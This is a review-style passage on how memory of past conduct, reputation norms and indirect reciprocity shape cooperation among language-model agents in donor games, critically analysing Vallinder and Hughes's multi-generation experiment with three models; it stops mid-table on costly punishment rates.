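# Memory of past conduct, reputation and indirect reciprocity among language-model agents

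## Language-model agents, their memory and the donor game

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In a language-model agent, software repeatedly sends such a model a description of a situation and carries out the action given in its reply. People and companies are starting to let agents act for them, so agents will increasingly deal with other agents they have never met. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that secures a restaurant table by making many reservations and cancelling most of them at the last minute. The restaurants it cancels on find out too late, and the next restaurant won't know what it did unless somebody passes the information on.

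Human societies deal with this problem partly through reputation. If people can find out how a stranger behaved in the past and treat them accordingly, behaving well can benefit the stranger even when the two parties meet only once. Researchers have begun to test whether reputation works the same way among language-model agents. In most of these tests, the agents play simple games for points and get some record of how their partners treated other players earlier.

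These experiments raise two questions. The first is how much of the observed cooperation comes from memory. Some of it may not, since Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, found models that sometimes helped strangers even when only the recipient would ever know. The second is why models with the same memory behave differently. Vallinder and Hughes gave three models the same instructions and the same sort of history, but on average only the groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more cooperative over time. Any answer has to separate the effects of memory from those of the base model, meaning the trained language model that produces the agent's decisions, apart from its prompts, memory and tools.

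### What an agent can remember

A language model retains nothing between calls. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change, so any other information it uses must be in the prompt. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the whole conversation every time. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the old text still counts as input. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens (the word fragments that models process) again at each turn of a chained conversation. Anthropic's stored threads, a beta feature, expire five minutes after the last request.

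An agent "remembers" a partner only when software saves the relevant text and later puts it back into the prompt. The space for this text is limited. OpenAI warns that part of the output may be lost if a conversation outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request. The text can also be false. Anthropic notes that a developer can write the earlier replies in a conversation, so they need not have come from the model. An experimenter can therefore give an agent whatever past the experiment requires, and anyone else who controls the prompt can do the same outside the laboratory.

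*Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) defines memory as any persistent state that is written during training or use and later has a systematic effect on the output. This includes the model's weights, so the definition is too broad for separating a record from the model that reads it. This section covers text outside the weights, which *Learning to Remember* (2026) classes as nonparametric memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent's memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. For reputation, it matters who writes and who reads, and the experiments arrange this in four ways.

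An agent may keep private notes. In Zhu and colleagues' ALIGN system, each agent has a file of its past observations, actions and rewards, together with short reflections that the model writes about the agent's performance. The software pastes this file into the prompt whenever the agent has to act.

The environment, meaning the software that runs the game, may instead write a history of the partner and show it to the agent that must decide. In one of Vallinder and Hughes's prompts, an agent in round 4 reads that its partner gave away 60% of its resources in round 3, that the recipient had given 50% in round 2, and that the recipient of that donation had given 50% in round 1. This chain of past donations is the trace. The players don't write it, so they cannot falsify it.

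Many agents write to a public log, and many read it. In ALIGN, the agent affected by a decision posts a message of fewer than 150 words about what the other agent did, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent can read all the messages. Gossip is a message like this, from one agent to others about a third agent's conduct. It may be wrong or dishonest because its writers have their own interests.

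Finally, an agent may inherit strategies from agents that played before it. Vallinder and Hughes ran their games in generations. After each generation, they kept the better-scoring half of the agents, showed the newcomers the survivors' strategies and scores, and asked them to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. An inherited strategy is a sentence about how to play, such as how much to give in the first round and how to respond to a stingy partner. It contains no information about any particular agent and applies to every stranger in the same way.

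Each experiment gives donors two of these kinds of text. A donor in the Vallinder and Hughes game has a trace and a strategy that may descend from earlier agents, while a donor in ALIGN has private notes and the public log. A result from either experiment therefore does not by itself show which kind of text caused it.

### One round of the donor game

Most of this research uses the donor game, also called the donation game. One player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Zhu and colleagues set c = 1 and b = 5. A donor that gives loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5, for a combined gain of 4. If the donor refuses, both get 0. The recipient has no move and cannot repay the donor in the same round, so a donor that considers only that round does better to refuse.

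Now let roles alternate, so that every agent is donor once and recipient once. What an agent earns over those two turns depends on its own choice and on what the others do:

| | The others give | The others refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives | +4 | −1 |
| The agent refuses | +5 | 0 |

Refusing earns one more point in either column. But if everyone refuses, each gets 0 instead of the 4 they would get if everyone gave. This is a social dilemma, in which the choice that is better for each individual leaves everyone worse off when everyone makes it.

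The gap grows with repetition. Zhu and colleagues had nine agents play 36 rounds, one pair at a time, so each agent met each of the other eight once, four times as donor and four times as recipient. If everyone gives, each agent finishes with 4 × 5 − 4 × 1 = 16 points (ignoring a small discount on later rounds), and the group has 144. If nobody gives, they all finish with 0. A single agent that always refuses, among eight that always give, collects 20. The four agents it refused finish with 11 each, and the group total drops to 128. The refusing agent can collect 20 only as long as the others do not know about its refusals or do not act on what they know.

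Vallinder and Hughes used a graded version of the donor game, in which the donor can give any amount and the recipient receives double. The dilemma is the same, but a partner's record shows what percentage they gave rather than only whether they gave.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

If the same two players kept meeting, giving could benefit the giver without any public record. Direct reciprocity means helping someone because they helped you or may help you later, which requires only each side's own memory of the other. Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others, so that a good record earns help from third parties. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, breaks it into two steps, in which A observes B helping C and then A helps B. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, stressed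 that indirect reciprocity does not require the same two individuals ever to meet again. However, information about past conduct must reach third parties and stay attached to the right individual. Milinski opens his review with a remark by David Haig of Harvard: "For direct reciprocity you need a face, for indirect reciprocity you need a name".

Vallinder and Hughes distinguish both from upstream reciprocity, in which someone who has received help becomes more likely to help whoever comes next. Upstream reciprocators ignore the recipient's past, so agents that behaved this way could give a good deal in an experiment without reading anybody's record.

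Experimenters change partners between rounds to keep direct reciprocity out of the results. If two agents might meet again, a donor could give in the hope of repayment, so its gift would be weak evidence that the record had any influence. In the ALIGN donation game no pair plays twice, and the agents' prompt includes this rule. Vallinder and Hughes also report that no agent ever faces a former partner, but this cannot be strictly true, because each of the 12 agents plays in all 12 rounds and has only 11 possible partners. Repeat meetings probably matter little, because the donation prompt lists none of the donor's own earlier meetings, which leaves it little to reciprocate.

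When rematching pairs an agent with a partner it has never met, the agent's private notes contain nothing first-hand about that partner, although they show how generous the population has been so far. The agent can tell one stranger from another only with a history from the environment or a public log.

### Scores, context and punishment

A record is any stored information about an agent's past conduct that a later partner can read. A reputation is the judgment others form from that record by applying an assessment norm, a rule that determines which actions towards which partners earn a good or bad reputation.

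The simplest reputation measure is the image score. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, an individual gains one point each time it helps and loses one each time it refuses, so an agent that gave three times and refused once has a score of +2. Zhu and colleagues compute the same score for their agents to measure outcomes.

An image score uses only first-order information, which covers what the agent did. Second-order information also covers how the agent's partner had behaved. An agent that refused to help in its last round looks selfish on first-order information alone. If the record also shows that the partner had been refusing everyone else, the refusal looks like a reasonable response, and some assessment norms treat it as justified punishment and leave the agent's reputation intact. Vallinder and Hughes included what the recipient's previous partner had done in their experiment's trace because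 they considered it the minimum that would let such a norm emerge.

A donor that refuses to help keeps what it would have given, whereas costly punishment means spending one's own resources to reduce someone else's. Vallinder and Hughes added costly punishment to one version of their game, where a donor could spend x units to take 2x away from the recipient. Milinski describes experiments in which people contribute to a shared pot and can then pay €1 to make another player lose €3. Contributions stay high, but the costs of punishing and being punished usually cancel out the gain.

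### Evidence from people

The standard laboratory test of indirect reciprocity in humans comes from *Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000). Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under pseudonyms, and in each of six rounds every student was a donor once and a receiver once. A donor could pay 2 francs to give the receiver 4. The experimenters told the players that direct reciprocity was impossible, and everyone could see all the receiver's earlier choices as a donor. In seven of the eight groups, receivers who got money had a higher average image score than those who got none. Students who seldom gave money gave only to players with very high scores. *Cooperation through image scoring* (Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei, 2020) repeated the study with six groups of ten and found the same central result.

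People appear to make less use of second-order information. In an experiment Milinski describes, each group of six subjects also included a player secretly instructed always to refuse. Subjects who refused that player had a good excuse, but others then refused them almost as often as plain image scoring predicts. Groups given second-order information did not behave in an obviously different way from groups given only first-order information, probably, Milinski thinks, because all the players had watched the earlier interactions. However, later studies cited in the review *Helping in humans and other animals* did find that people take context into account. A more basic problem, according to the same review, is that there is very little evidence of indirect reciprocity outside the laboratory. People care about their reputations, but that alone does not show that third parties go out of their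 way to reward people with good ones.

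## When a record of past conduct makes cooperation pay

A good record earns help from later partners, and a short calculation shows how much that help has to be worth before giving pays.

### The cost of a single refusal

Suppose that every agent alternates between donor and recipient, that everyone sees every choice, and that all agents follow a rule called grim trigger, which is to give until anyone refuses and then refuse forever. Suppose also that agents value a point in the next round at γ points now, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. This factor can represent impatience or, as *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) points out, the chance that the game continues for another round.

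A donor that refuses keeps its c but gets no help afterwards, so refusing is worth 0. A donor that gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the round after that, and so on. In today's points this is

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …

Each payment and the benefit that follows it form a pair. The first pair is worth γb − c, and each later pair is worth γ² times the one before. Since 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ²), giving is worth

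(γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

The denominator is positive, so giving is at least as good as refusing whenever γ ≥ c/b, as Zhu and colleagues show. With their b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. At γ = 0.9, a donor about to move gains 18.4 points by keeping an unbroken record. At γ = 0.2 the donor gains nothing, and at γ = 0.1 the donor loses half a point by giving.

The formula assumes that an agent's turn to receive comes one round after its turn to give. In the nine-agent game only one pair plays per round, so each agent waits about 4.5 rounds between turns. If the turns were evenly spaced, γ per round would have to be about 0.7.

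### Who knows, and whether the game ends

Zhu and colleagues prove four propositions about this game. They look for subgame-perfect equilibria, sets of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. This must hold at every point the game might reach, including points reached only by mistake.

| Length of the game | Who learns what the donor did | Result |
|---|---|---|
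| Known last round | Everyone | Refusing every time is the only equilibrium |
| No last round | Only the donor and the recipient | Refusing every time is the only equilibrium |
| No last round | Everyone | Cooperation is an equilibrium if γ ≥ c/b |
| No last round | The recipient, who posts a public message | Cooperation is an equilibrium if γ ≥ c/b |

If the last round is known, a good record gives donors no reason to cooperate in any round. In round 36 of 36, a good record has no further use, so the donor refuses. The donor in round 35 knows this will happen whatever it does, so it refuses too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, whose games had a fixed length. The cooperation in that experiment therefore needs an explanation other than agents correctly calculating their future rewards.

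Natural selection could sustain cooperation without rational calculation. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, each player has a fixed rule for whom to help, and players who earn more points leave more offspring. They cannot decide to refuse help only in the last round, so a fixed number of rounds does not undo cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes's agents, which inherit strategies from high scorers, are in some ways closer to these players than to the rational players in the propositions.

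### Cooperation without public information

The second proposition seems to contradict older work in economics. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only its own experience. In the model, as Pei (2023) sets it out in *Lecture 16*, an even number of players meet in random pairs over infinitely many rounds. The two players in a pair choose simultaneously whether to cooperate, and neither ever learns whom it is facing. Each player cooperates until it sees a defection in one of its own matches, then defects forever.

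Suppose that in a group of four, A defects on B, and B then starts defecting too. In the next round, A and B have a one in three chance of meeting each other. Otherwise each of them meets one of the two remaining cooperators, and from then on all four defect. Under this contagious punishment, A is punished by players who don't know who defected first.

Camera and Gioffré give a way to test whether the threat of punishment is strong enough to deter defection. Let φ be the share of future rounds, weighted by the discount factor, in which the first defector still meets cooperators. If both players can give at once, with b = 5 and c = 1, a defector earns 5 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, while steady cooperation earns 4 every round. Defecting does not pay if φ is at most 0.8. When everyone sees everything, the defector meets a cooperator only once, so φ = 1 − γ and the threshold is again γ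 = 0.2. For the group of four with private observation, φ is (1 − γ)(3 + γ)/(3 − γ), and γ must be at least 0.38. The players need more patience because private observation delays the punishment. The delay grows with the size of the group, since the number of defectors can at most double each round.

Zhu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their proof assumes that other agents' strategies depend only on public information. A recipient that was refused may remember it, but the memory does not change how it treats others. Their rule that no pair meets twice would not stop contagion by itself, since A could still meet C after B had refused C. But an endless game under this rule needs an unlimited supply of strangers, because any finite group runs out of new pairs (nine agents form only 36). With unlimited strangers, the chain of refusals may never get back to A. Kandori's population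 is finite, and old partners do meet again without recognising each other.

The proposition therefore holds for agents that ignore their own experience or never run out of new partners. It does not cover a small closed group whose members keep private notes and act on them. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' ALIGN system keep such notes.

Contagious punishment works only if players are willing to spread it. A player that has just seen its first defection may prefer to keep cooperating, because that slows the collapse of cooperation. Kandori's theorem avoids this problem by requiring a large loss from cooperating with a defector, but Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the group grows. In the donation game the loss is only c, the same as the gain from defecting on a cooperator.

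Ellison removed the requirement in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After each round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, everyone returns to cooperation. Because this amnesty may soon end a collapse of cooperation, a player gains little by holding back its punishment. Sufficiently patient players can then cooperate under any prisoner's dilemma payoffs, even with rare accidental defections. Cooperation is harder to sustain when some players always defect. Pei explains that after an amnesty, a player who suspects there are many such players may see no reason to cooperate again.

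### Partners who may not know the score

A simplified version of Nowak and Sigmund's model covers the case where a donor only sometimes knows the recipient's record. An agent's image is good if it gave on its last turn as donor and bad if it refused. Discriminators know a given recipient's image with probability q and otherwise assume it is good. They refuse to help only when they know the image is bad. Defectors never help.

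A good image makes no difference with a donor that doesn't know it, because that donor would help anyway. It brings the benefit b only in the fraction q of cases where the donor does know. Giving therefore costs c and brings in qb, so discriminators can hold off defectors only if

qb > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, more than one donor in five must know the recipient's score (q > 0.2). There must also be enough rounds for later donors to respond to an agent's refusal to help. Nowak and Sigmund find that the average number of rounds per generation has to exceed (qb + c)/(qb − c). This threshold is 1.5 rounds when every donor knows the score, and it rises to 9 at q = 0.25, just above the minimum.

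Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, studied agents that learn by reinforcement, trying out actions and repeating the ones that earn more. They arrived at γq > c/b, which combines the two conditions. Their agents always refused bad recipients and learned only whether to give to good ones, so the result does not show whether an agent would choose to refuse a bad recipient.

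### Why a refusal needs an excuse

Under image scoring, a donor often has no incentive to refuse a bad recipient. Refusing saves c but gives the donor a bad image, so it loses qb on its next turn to receive. If qb > c, the donor does better to help. The same condition makes it worthwhile to help good recipients, so the donor has just as much reason to help everyone.

Agents that help everyone are second-order free riders, which *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines as players who do not give up any payoff to punish the free riders they meet. In a population without defectors, they behave just like discriminators because there is nobody to refuse. Nowak and Sigmund found that the number of unconditional helpers can then grow by chance. Once discriminators become too rare, defectors can exploit the unconditional helpers and take over, until discriminators return and drive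 them out. This cycle repeated endlessly in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations. When they left out the unconditional helpers, cooperation lasted much longer.

The same problem affects the proof that Zhu and colleagues give for public gossip. In their proof, donors give to recipients that nobody has reported for refusing and refuse all others, and recipients report truthfully. Consider a donor with a clean record that meets a recipient that has been reported for refusing. If the donor refuses, as the rule requires, the recipient reports the refusal and nobody helps the donor again. If it gives, it loses c now and receives b in the next round, which is worth at least γb − c. The proof does not cover this case. Whenever γ > c/b, the donor does better by breaking the rule, so the strategies are not an equilibrium.

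The repair is to judge refusals by whom the donor refused. The four best-known assessment norms that use at most the donor's action and the recipient's reputation differ only in how they treat dealings with bad recipients:

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Shunning | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
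| Gave to a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Bad | Good |

Simple standing and stern judging allow justified punishment, meaning that a donor can refuse a bad recipient and keep its good reputation. Refusing any recipient saves c, but under stern judging refusing a good one also loses b one round later. If roles alternate and everyone shares the same judgments, giving to good recipients and refusing bad ones is the best choice at every point of the game whenever γ ≥ c/b. The proposition about public gossip then holds again, as long as recipients report truthfully. They have no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth, because a report does not affect the reporter's own payoff.

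The norms lead to very different results when some judgments are wrong. Suppose that every donor gives to good recipients and refuses bad ones, and that 2% of judgments are mistaken. Under simple standing or stern judging, a donor that follows this rule earns a good reputation unless it is misjudged, so 98% of agents are good at any time and 98% of donors give. Under image scoring and shunning, a donor that refuses a bad recipient becomes bad itself, and the next donor to meet it refuses it and becomes bad too. If everyone starts out good, the share of good agents falls to 75% once each agent has been a donor about 17 times, and it keeps falling towards 50%.

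### What the leading eight have in common

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa, in papers from 2004 and 2006, searched for successful norms systematically. They let the new reputation depend on the donor's action and on the previous reputations of both donor and recipient, which gives 256 possible assessment norms. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (2023) distinguishes an assessment rule of this sort from an action rule, which tells donors whom to help. Ohtsuki and Iwasa combined each assessment norm with each of 16 action rules. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight kept cooperation high and could not be invaded by any other action rule. These are the leading eight, and their assessment norms share the following entries:

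| Donor's reputation | Recipient's reputation | Donor's action | New reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Good | Gives | Good |
| Good or bad | Good | Refuses | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Refuses | Good |
| Good | Bad | Gives | Varies |
| Bad | Bad | Gives | Varies |
| Bad | Bad | Refuses | Varies |

The three open entries can each be good or bad, which makes eight norms. Under the fixed entries, an agent earns a good reputation by helping good recipients and loses it by refusing them, a bad agent can redeem itself by helping a good one, and a good agent may refuse a bad one without penalty. Image scoring and shunning fail the last requirement. Simple standing and stern judging meet all four and belong to the eight.

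Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, extended the search to 1,048,576 combinations and to other two-player dilemmas. The most stable cooperative combinations were those where an agent earned a good reputation exactly when it followed the action rule, provided its partner followed the rule too. Only two of the leading eight have this property: stern judging and L2, which also has bad agents help other bad agents to make amends.

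L2 was the only one of the eight that stayed stable in every dilemma when errors were very rare. Stern judging failed in some snowdrift games, where the best reply to a partner that defects is to cooperate. This changes little for the donor game, where all eight were already known to work. It matters more for tests like that of Tewolde and colleagues, who put language models with reputation records into four different dilemmas.

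### When observers disagree

Most of this theory assumes that everyone has the same opinion of each agent. In the model of Peña and colleagues, a single observer judges each encounter and the whole population accepts its judgment. Agents that read the same log and judge it for themselves may disagree, particularly if they run on different language models that apply different norms.

Stern judging works badly when observers disagree. Suppose two observers watch A refuse to help C. The observer who thinks C is good now thinks A is bad, and the observer who thinks C is bad now thinks A is good. If A had helped, they would still disagree, with the verdicts reversed. Apart from new mistakes, two observers agree about A only if they agreed about C, so old disagreements pass from agent to agent and new mistakes add to them. If each observer independently misjudges 2% of acts, their rate of agreement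 falls from 100% to 75% after eight or nine rounds of judgments and then approaches 50%, the level expected by chance.

Image scoring avoids this problem because both observers look only at whether A gave, so they agree about 96% of the time however much they disagreed before. Simple standing falls in between, because a gift always counts as good but the judgment of a refusal depends on what each observer thought of the recipient. Considering the recipient's reputation protects justified refusals, but it can also make observers disagree. A public verdict that everybody accepts would avoid this trade-off, but a verdict posted by an interested party creates other problems, which the gossip experiments examine.

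Observers can also disagree because they have seen different things. Nowak and Sigmund simulated this with image scores. About ten random onlookers saw each interaction, and every player kept its own scores of the others. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. The number of interactions per player was the same at each group size, but players in larger groups saw a smaller fraction of what the others did. The result therefore mainly reflects missing information and does not measure the harm mistaken judgments would do.

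### Universal defection is always possible

None of these conditions guarantees cooperation. If all other agents refuse whatever the record contains, a gift costs c and brings nothing back, so refusing is the best reply. Zhu and colleagues point out that universal defection therefore remains an equilibrium even with public gossip and a high γ. Similarly, the general theorem that Tewolde and colleagues prove for reputation systems shows that rational players can reach a better outcome than mutual defection in equilibrium, but not that they will.

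In Nowak and Sigmund's model, the outcome depends on the population's initial mix. If everyone knows all scores and w is the probability of another round, discriminators beat defectors only if they make up more than c(2 − w)/(bw) of the population. With b = 5, c = 1 and an average of ten rounds, that threshold is about 24%. Below it, defectors win even though qb is five times c.

Learning may get a population out of universal defection, but the evidence is mixed. In simulations by Geng and colleagues, agents that began by always refusing could learn each of the leading eight strategies, although the experimenters had fixed the matching assessment norm in advance. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) placed a single learner in a population that already followed simple standing or stern judging and let the learner choose how much to give. With four standard learning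 methods, the learner ended up treating all partners alike whenever success required treating them differently. The team's own method, which traces how each action affects the agent's later income by changing its reputation, reached 99% of what full cooperation would have earned.

A language-model agent's first moves come from its base model and prompt, so two models with the same γ, b, c and record can start on different sides of the threshold.

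## Donor games with inherited strategies and paid punishment

Vallinder and Hughes released their experiment in December 2024 and presented a short version in 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the design is still worth studying because each donor gets a record of its partner's conduct, and success determines which strategies the next agents inherit.

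### Twelve agents over ten generations

Each run starts with 12 agents that use the same model. Each agent reads the rules and writes a strategy in one sentence. It then gets 10 units and plays 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. A donor's prompt contains its strategy, the trace and the current holdings of both agents. The trace is empty in round 1 and grows by one step per round until it reaches three steps. When the game ends, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and everyone starts again with 10 units. A run lasts ten generations, and Vallinder and Hughes made five runs with each model. The generations represent the successive versions of a model that a company releases.

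An agent that receives in the last round ends up much richer than one that gives. To correct for this, each generation plays the game twice, so that every agent receives in the last round once, and agents are ranked by the average of their two scores. Giving is also a little less attractive than in the usual donor game because agents survive by rank, and a donor that gives up 10 units provides 20 to an agent competing with it for one of the six places.

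Vallinder and Hughes left the number of rounds out of the prompts so that no agent could reason backwards from the last round. One Claude agent's strategy included a change after round 15, though the game ended at round 12. Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed number of rounds makes refusal the only rational choice, but that reasoning requires the agents to know the number.

Agents in Vallinder and Hughes's donor game must meet former partners, although Vallinder and Hughes claim they never do. Twelve rounds with 11 possible partners would already force a repeat, and alternating roles reduce the possible partners to six. The six agents that give in round 1 give in all the odd rounds, and the other six give in the even rounds, so each agent meets only members of the other half, each of them twice on average. The schedule can still ensure that no donor gives to the same recipient twice, since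 each agent gives six times and has six possible recipients. Vallinder and Hughes may have meant this, but their supplementary material does not include the pairings.

Agents have little opportunity for direct reciprocity even when they meet more than once. The prompt shows only the recipient's latest donation, so a donor would learn how the recipient had treated it only if the two had also met in the previous round.

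### Results for the three models

Vallinder and Hughes plot the average holdings at the end of each generation. The scale goes up to 6,000 units for Claude's runs, 600 for Gemini's and 40 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's average declined in all five runs, although the amounts were tiny. Several Gemini runs climbed for a few generations and then crashed. Claude's average rose strongly in three runs but not in the other two.

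The paper concludes that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but it did so in only three of five attempts. The differences between the models persisted when Vallinder and Hughes multiplied donations by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2. Claude's groups still became more cooperative, Gemini's changed little and GPT-4o's became less cooperative. Shortening the trace to one step reduced Claude's gains, but no version of the experiment removed the trace entirely.

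### How small differences in giving become large ones in wealth

Final holdings exaggerate differences in generosity. A gift doubles when it arrives, and the recipient can give it away again in the next round, so the gains from generosity compound. Vallinder and Hughes do not calculate the size of this effect, but it follows from the rules of their game.

Suppose that every donor gives the same fraction d of its holdings in every round. Let x be the holdings of an agent that is about to give and y the holdings of an agent that is about to receive. After the round the donor has (1 − d)x and the recipient has y + 2dx. The two then swap roles, so

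new x = y + 2dx

new y = (1 − d)x.

After a few rounds, both quantities grow by nearly the same factor g each time. Replacing new x with gx and new y with gy gives g² = 2dg + (1 − d), and therefore

g = d + √(d² − d + 1).

If everyone gives everything, g is 2 and the average after 12 rounds is 30,720, which is the maximum that Vallinder and Hughes state. Applying the two equations 12 times, starting from 10 units each, gives these averages for other values:

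| Share given in every round | Growth per round | Average holdings after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 6% | 1.03 | 14 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 37 |
| 44% | 1.31 | 238 |
| 54% | 1.41 | 554 |
| 75% | 1.65 | 3,483 |
| 90% | 1.85 | 12,996 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 30,720 |

An increase from 44% to 54% more than doubles the outcome. Real agents give different amounts in different rounds, so the table shows only the rough scale of the effect.

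The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, an interview with both researchers, puts Claude's result at 3,000 to 5,000 units. By the formula, that corresponds to donating a share of about 73% to 79%. The paper also reports that the average donation in Claude's best run rose by 4.35% per generation. If this is a relative increase, nine steps would raise a starting share of 50% to 54% to the same 73% to 79%. In the best runs of the other two models, donations rose by 1.23% per generation for Gemini and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

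The models therefore differ a great deal in generosity, but much less than in holdings. A group that gives 75% ends up about 240 times as rich as one that gives 6%, although the share it gives is only 12.5 times as large. Because of compounding, a model's average over several runs also mostly reflects its best runs. One run at 75% adds as much to the average as about 15 runs at 44%.

### Does the first generation decide the outcome?

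In the three Claude runs that succeeded, the first generation gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average. In the two that failed, it gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold of initial cooperation below which a group always ends in mutual defection. The idea has theoretical support, since discriminators in Nowak and Sigmund's model also need a minimum share of the population to beat defectors.

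Five runs cannot establish the threshold, though. If the first generation's generosity had nothing to do with the outcome, the two failed runs would still be the two least generous one time in ten. Vallinder and Hughes also proposed the threshold after seeing these runs, so the same runs cannot test it. The supplement plots ten more Claude runs with the same settings, but the paper does not report how much their first generations gave. A run with Claude cost $10.21, so a hundred more would have cost about $1,000.

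The first-generation average is also a poor measure of where a group started, because it covers all 12 rounds, including those in which agents were already reacting to each other. Strategies that respond well to generous partners raise this average and may also be why later generations do better. A cleaner test would set the opening donations by hand, leave the strategies otherwise unchanged, and see which groups recover.

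A single threshold cannot apply to all models either. In each model's best run, Claude's first generation was not much more generous than Gemini's, yet Gemini's groups made only weak gains. How agents respond to the trace seems to matter at least as much as how they start.

### How the strategies changed

Vallinder and Hughes print 18 strategies, nine from generation 1 and nine from generation 10. The first Claude strategy they show from generation 1 starts with a donation of 40%. After that, the donor gives the average of the donations in the trace, kept between 10% and 70%. The corresponding strategy from generation 10 starts at 62%. Later donations are a weighted average of the trace, with 76% of the weight on what the recipient gave, plus 19 percentage points, capped at 89%. If the recipient gave less than 24%, a separate rule reduces the donation to between 25% and 47%.

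GPT-4o's strategies moved the other way. Its generation 1 strategy starts at 20% and adds or subtracts 10 points depending on whether the recipient gave more or less than half. Its generation 10 strategy starts at 6%, rises by 7 points if anyone in the trace gave more than 50%, and never exceeds 42%. Gemini's strategies contain hardly any numbers in either generation. They recommend a "moderate" first donation, which the model must turn into an amount every time it plays.

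It is easy to work out what would happen if all 12 agents followed the same printed strategy (ignoring small random adjustments):

| Strategy | First donation | Later donations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, generation 1 | 40% | Stay at 40% |
| Claude, generation 10 | 62% | 81% in round 2, then 89% |
| GPT-4o, generation 1 | 20% | Fall to 10% and stay there |
| GPT-4o, generation 10 | 6% | Stay at 6% |

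The last group is stuck because its members would raise their donations only after seeing someone give more than 50%, and none of them can give more than 42%. Hardly anyone gives anything, even though the group has a working record of each member's conduct and a rule for rewarding generosity.

The two Claude strategies also respond very differently to a single refusal. Suppose everyone follows the generation 1 strategy and one agent gives nothing once. The next donor gives that agent 27%, because the average now includes a zero. Whoever meets this donor sees its low donation and gives 22%, and later donations settle at about 20%, half their earlier level. With the generation 10 strategy, the next donor gives 25%, later donors give 42%, 56%, 71% and 86%, and then donations return to the cap of 89%. The extra 19 points let this strategy punish a refusal and still restore donations within six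 rounds, which plain copying cannot do.

Other changes were probably less important. Vallinder and Hughes emphasise that strategies become more complex over the generations, especially with Claude, but some of the added clauses can never take effect. They point out that one clause raises donations in the final 14% of rounds, which agents can't identify without knowing when the game ends. Another strategy adjusts the donation if the recipient's last donation differs by more than 10% from a weighted average, 90% of which is that same donation. If the 10% means percentage points, the donations of the recipient and its earlier partner would have to differ by more than 100 points, which is impossible.

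The printed strategies also lack justified punishment, the norm Vallinder and Hughes designed the trace for. None of the 18 excuses a recipient for having refused a stingy partner. Most of those that use the earlier partner's conduct instead give more to a recipient whose partner was generous. Under Claude's generation 10 strategy, for example, a recipient that gave 30% to a generous partner gets more than one that gave 30% to a stingy partner, although the second had the better excuse. The agents seem to use the trace mainly as a sample of how generous the group is, which is one of two explanations Vallinder and Hughes offer for why its length matters.

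### Did selection favour generous agents?

If cooperation spread because generous agents did better, the survivors of each generation should have given more than the agents that dropped out. This was true in six generations of Claude's best run but only two of GPT-4o's. Vallinder and Hughes take this difference as a sign that Claude's groups had norms that rewarded cooperators.

The number for Claude is weak evidence that more generous agents were more likely to survive. A fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads at least six times in 38% of cases, and this was the best of five runs. The full paper calls the effect "quite weak", but the short AAMAS version states it without qualification. Something else must have contributed to the rise, possibly mutation bias, since new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read.

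Newcomers also have a chance to exploit the survivors because, as the host of The Cognitive Revolution remarks, new agents see what everyone else plans to do before they choose. A newcomer that reads six generous strategies could work out how little it can get away with giving. GPT-4o's newcomers did often give less than the survivors, but the paper does not show whether they reasoned this way.

### Paying to punish

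In the version with costly punishment, a donor could spend x units to take away 2x from the recipient, and the prompt added a reminder that others might do the same to the agent. In theory, donors should not need this option, because refusing to give already hurts the recipient and costs the donor nothing.

The three models used it at very different rates:

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Effect on final holdings |
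|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Somewhat higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

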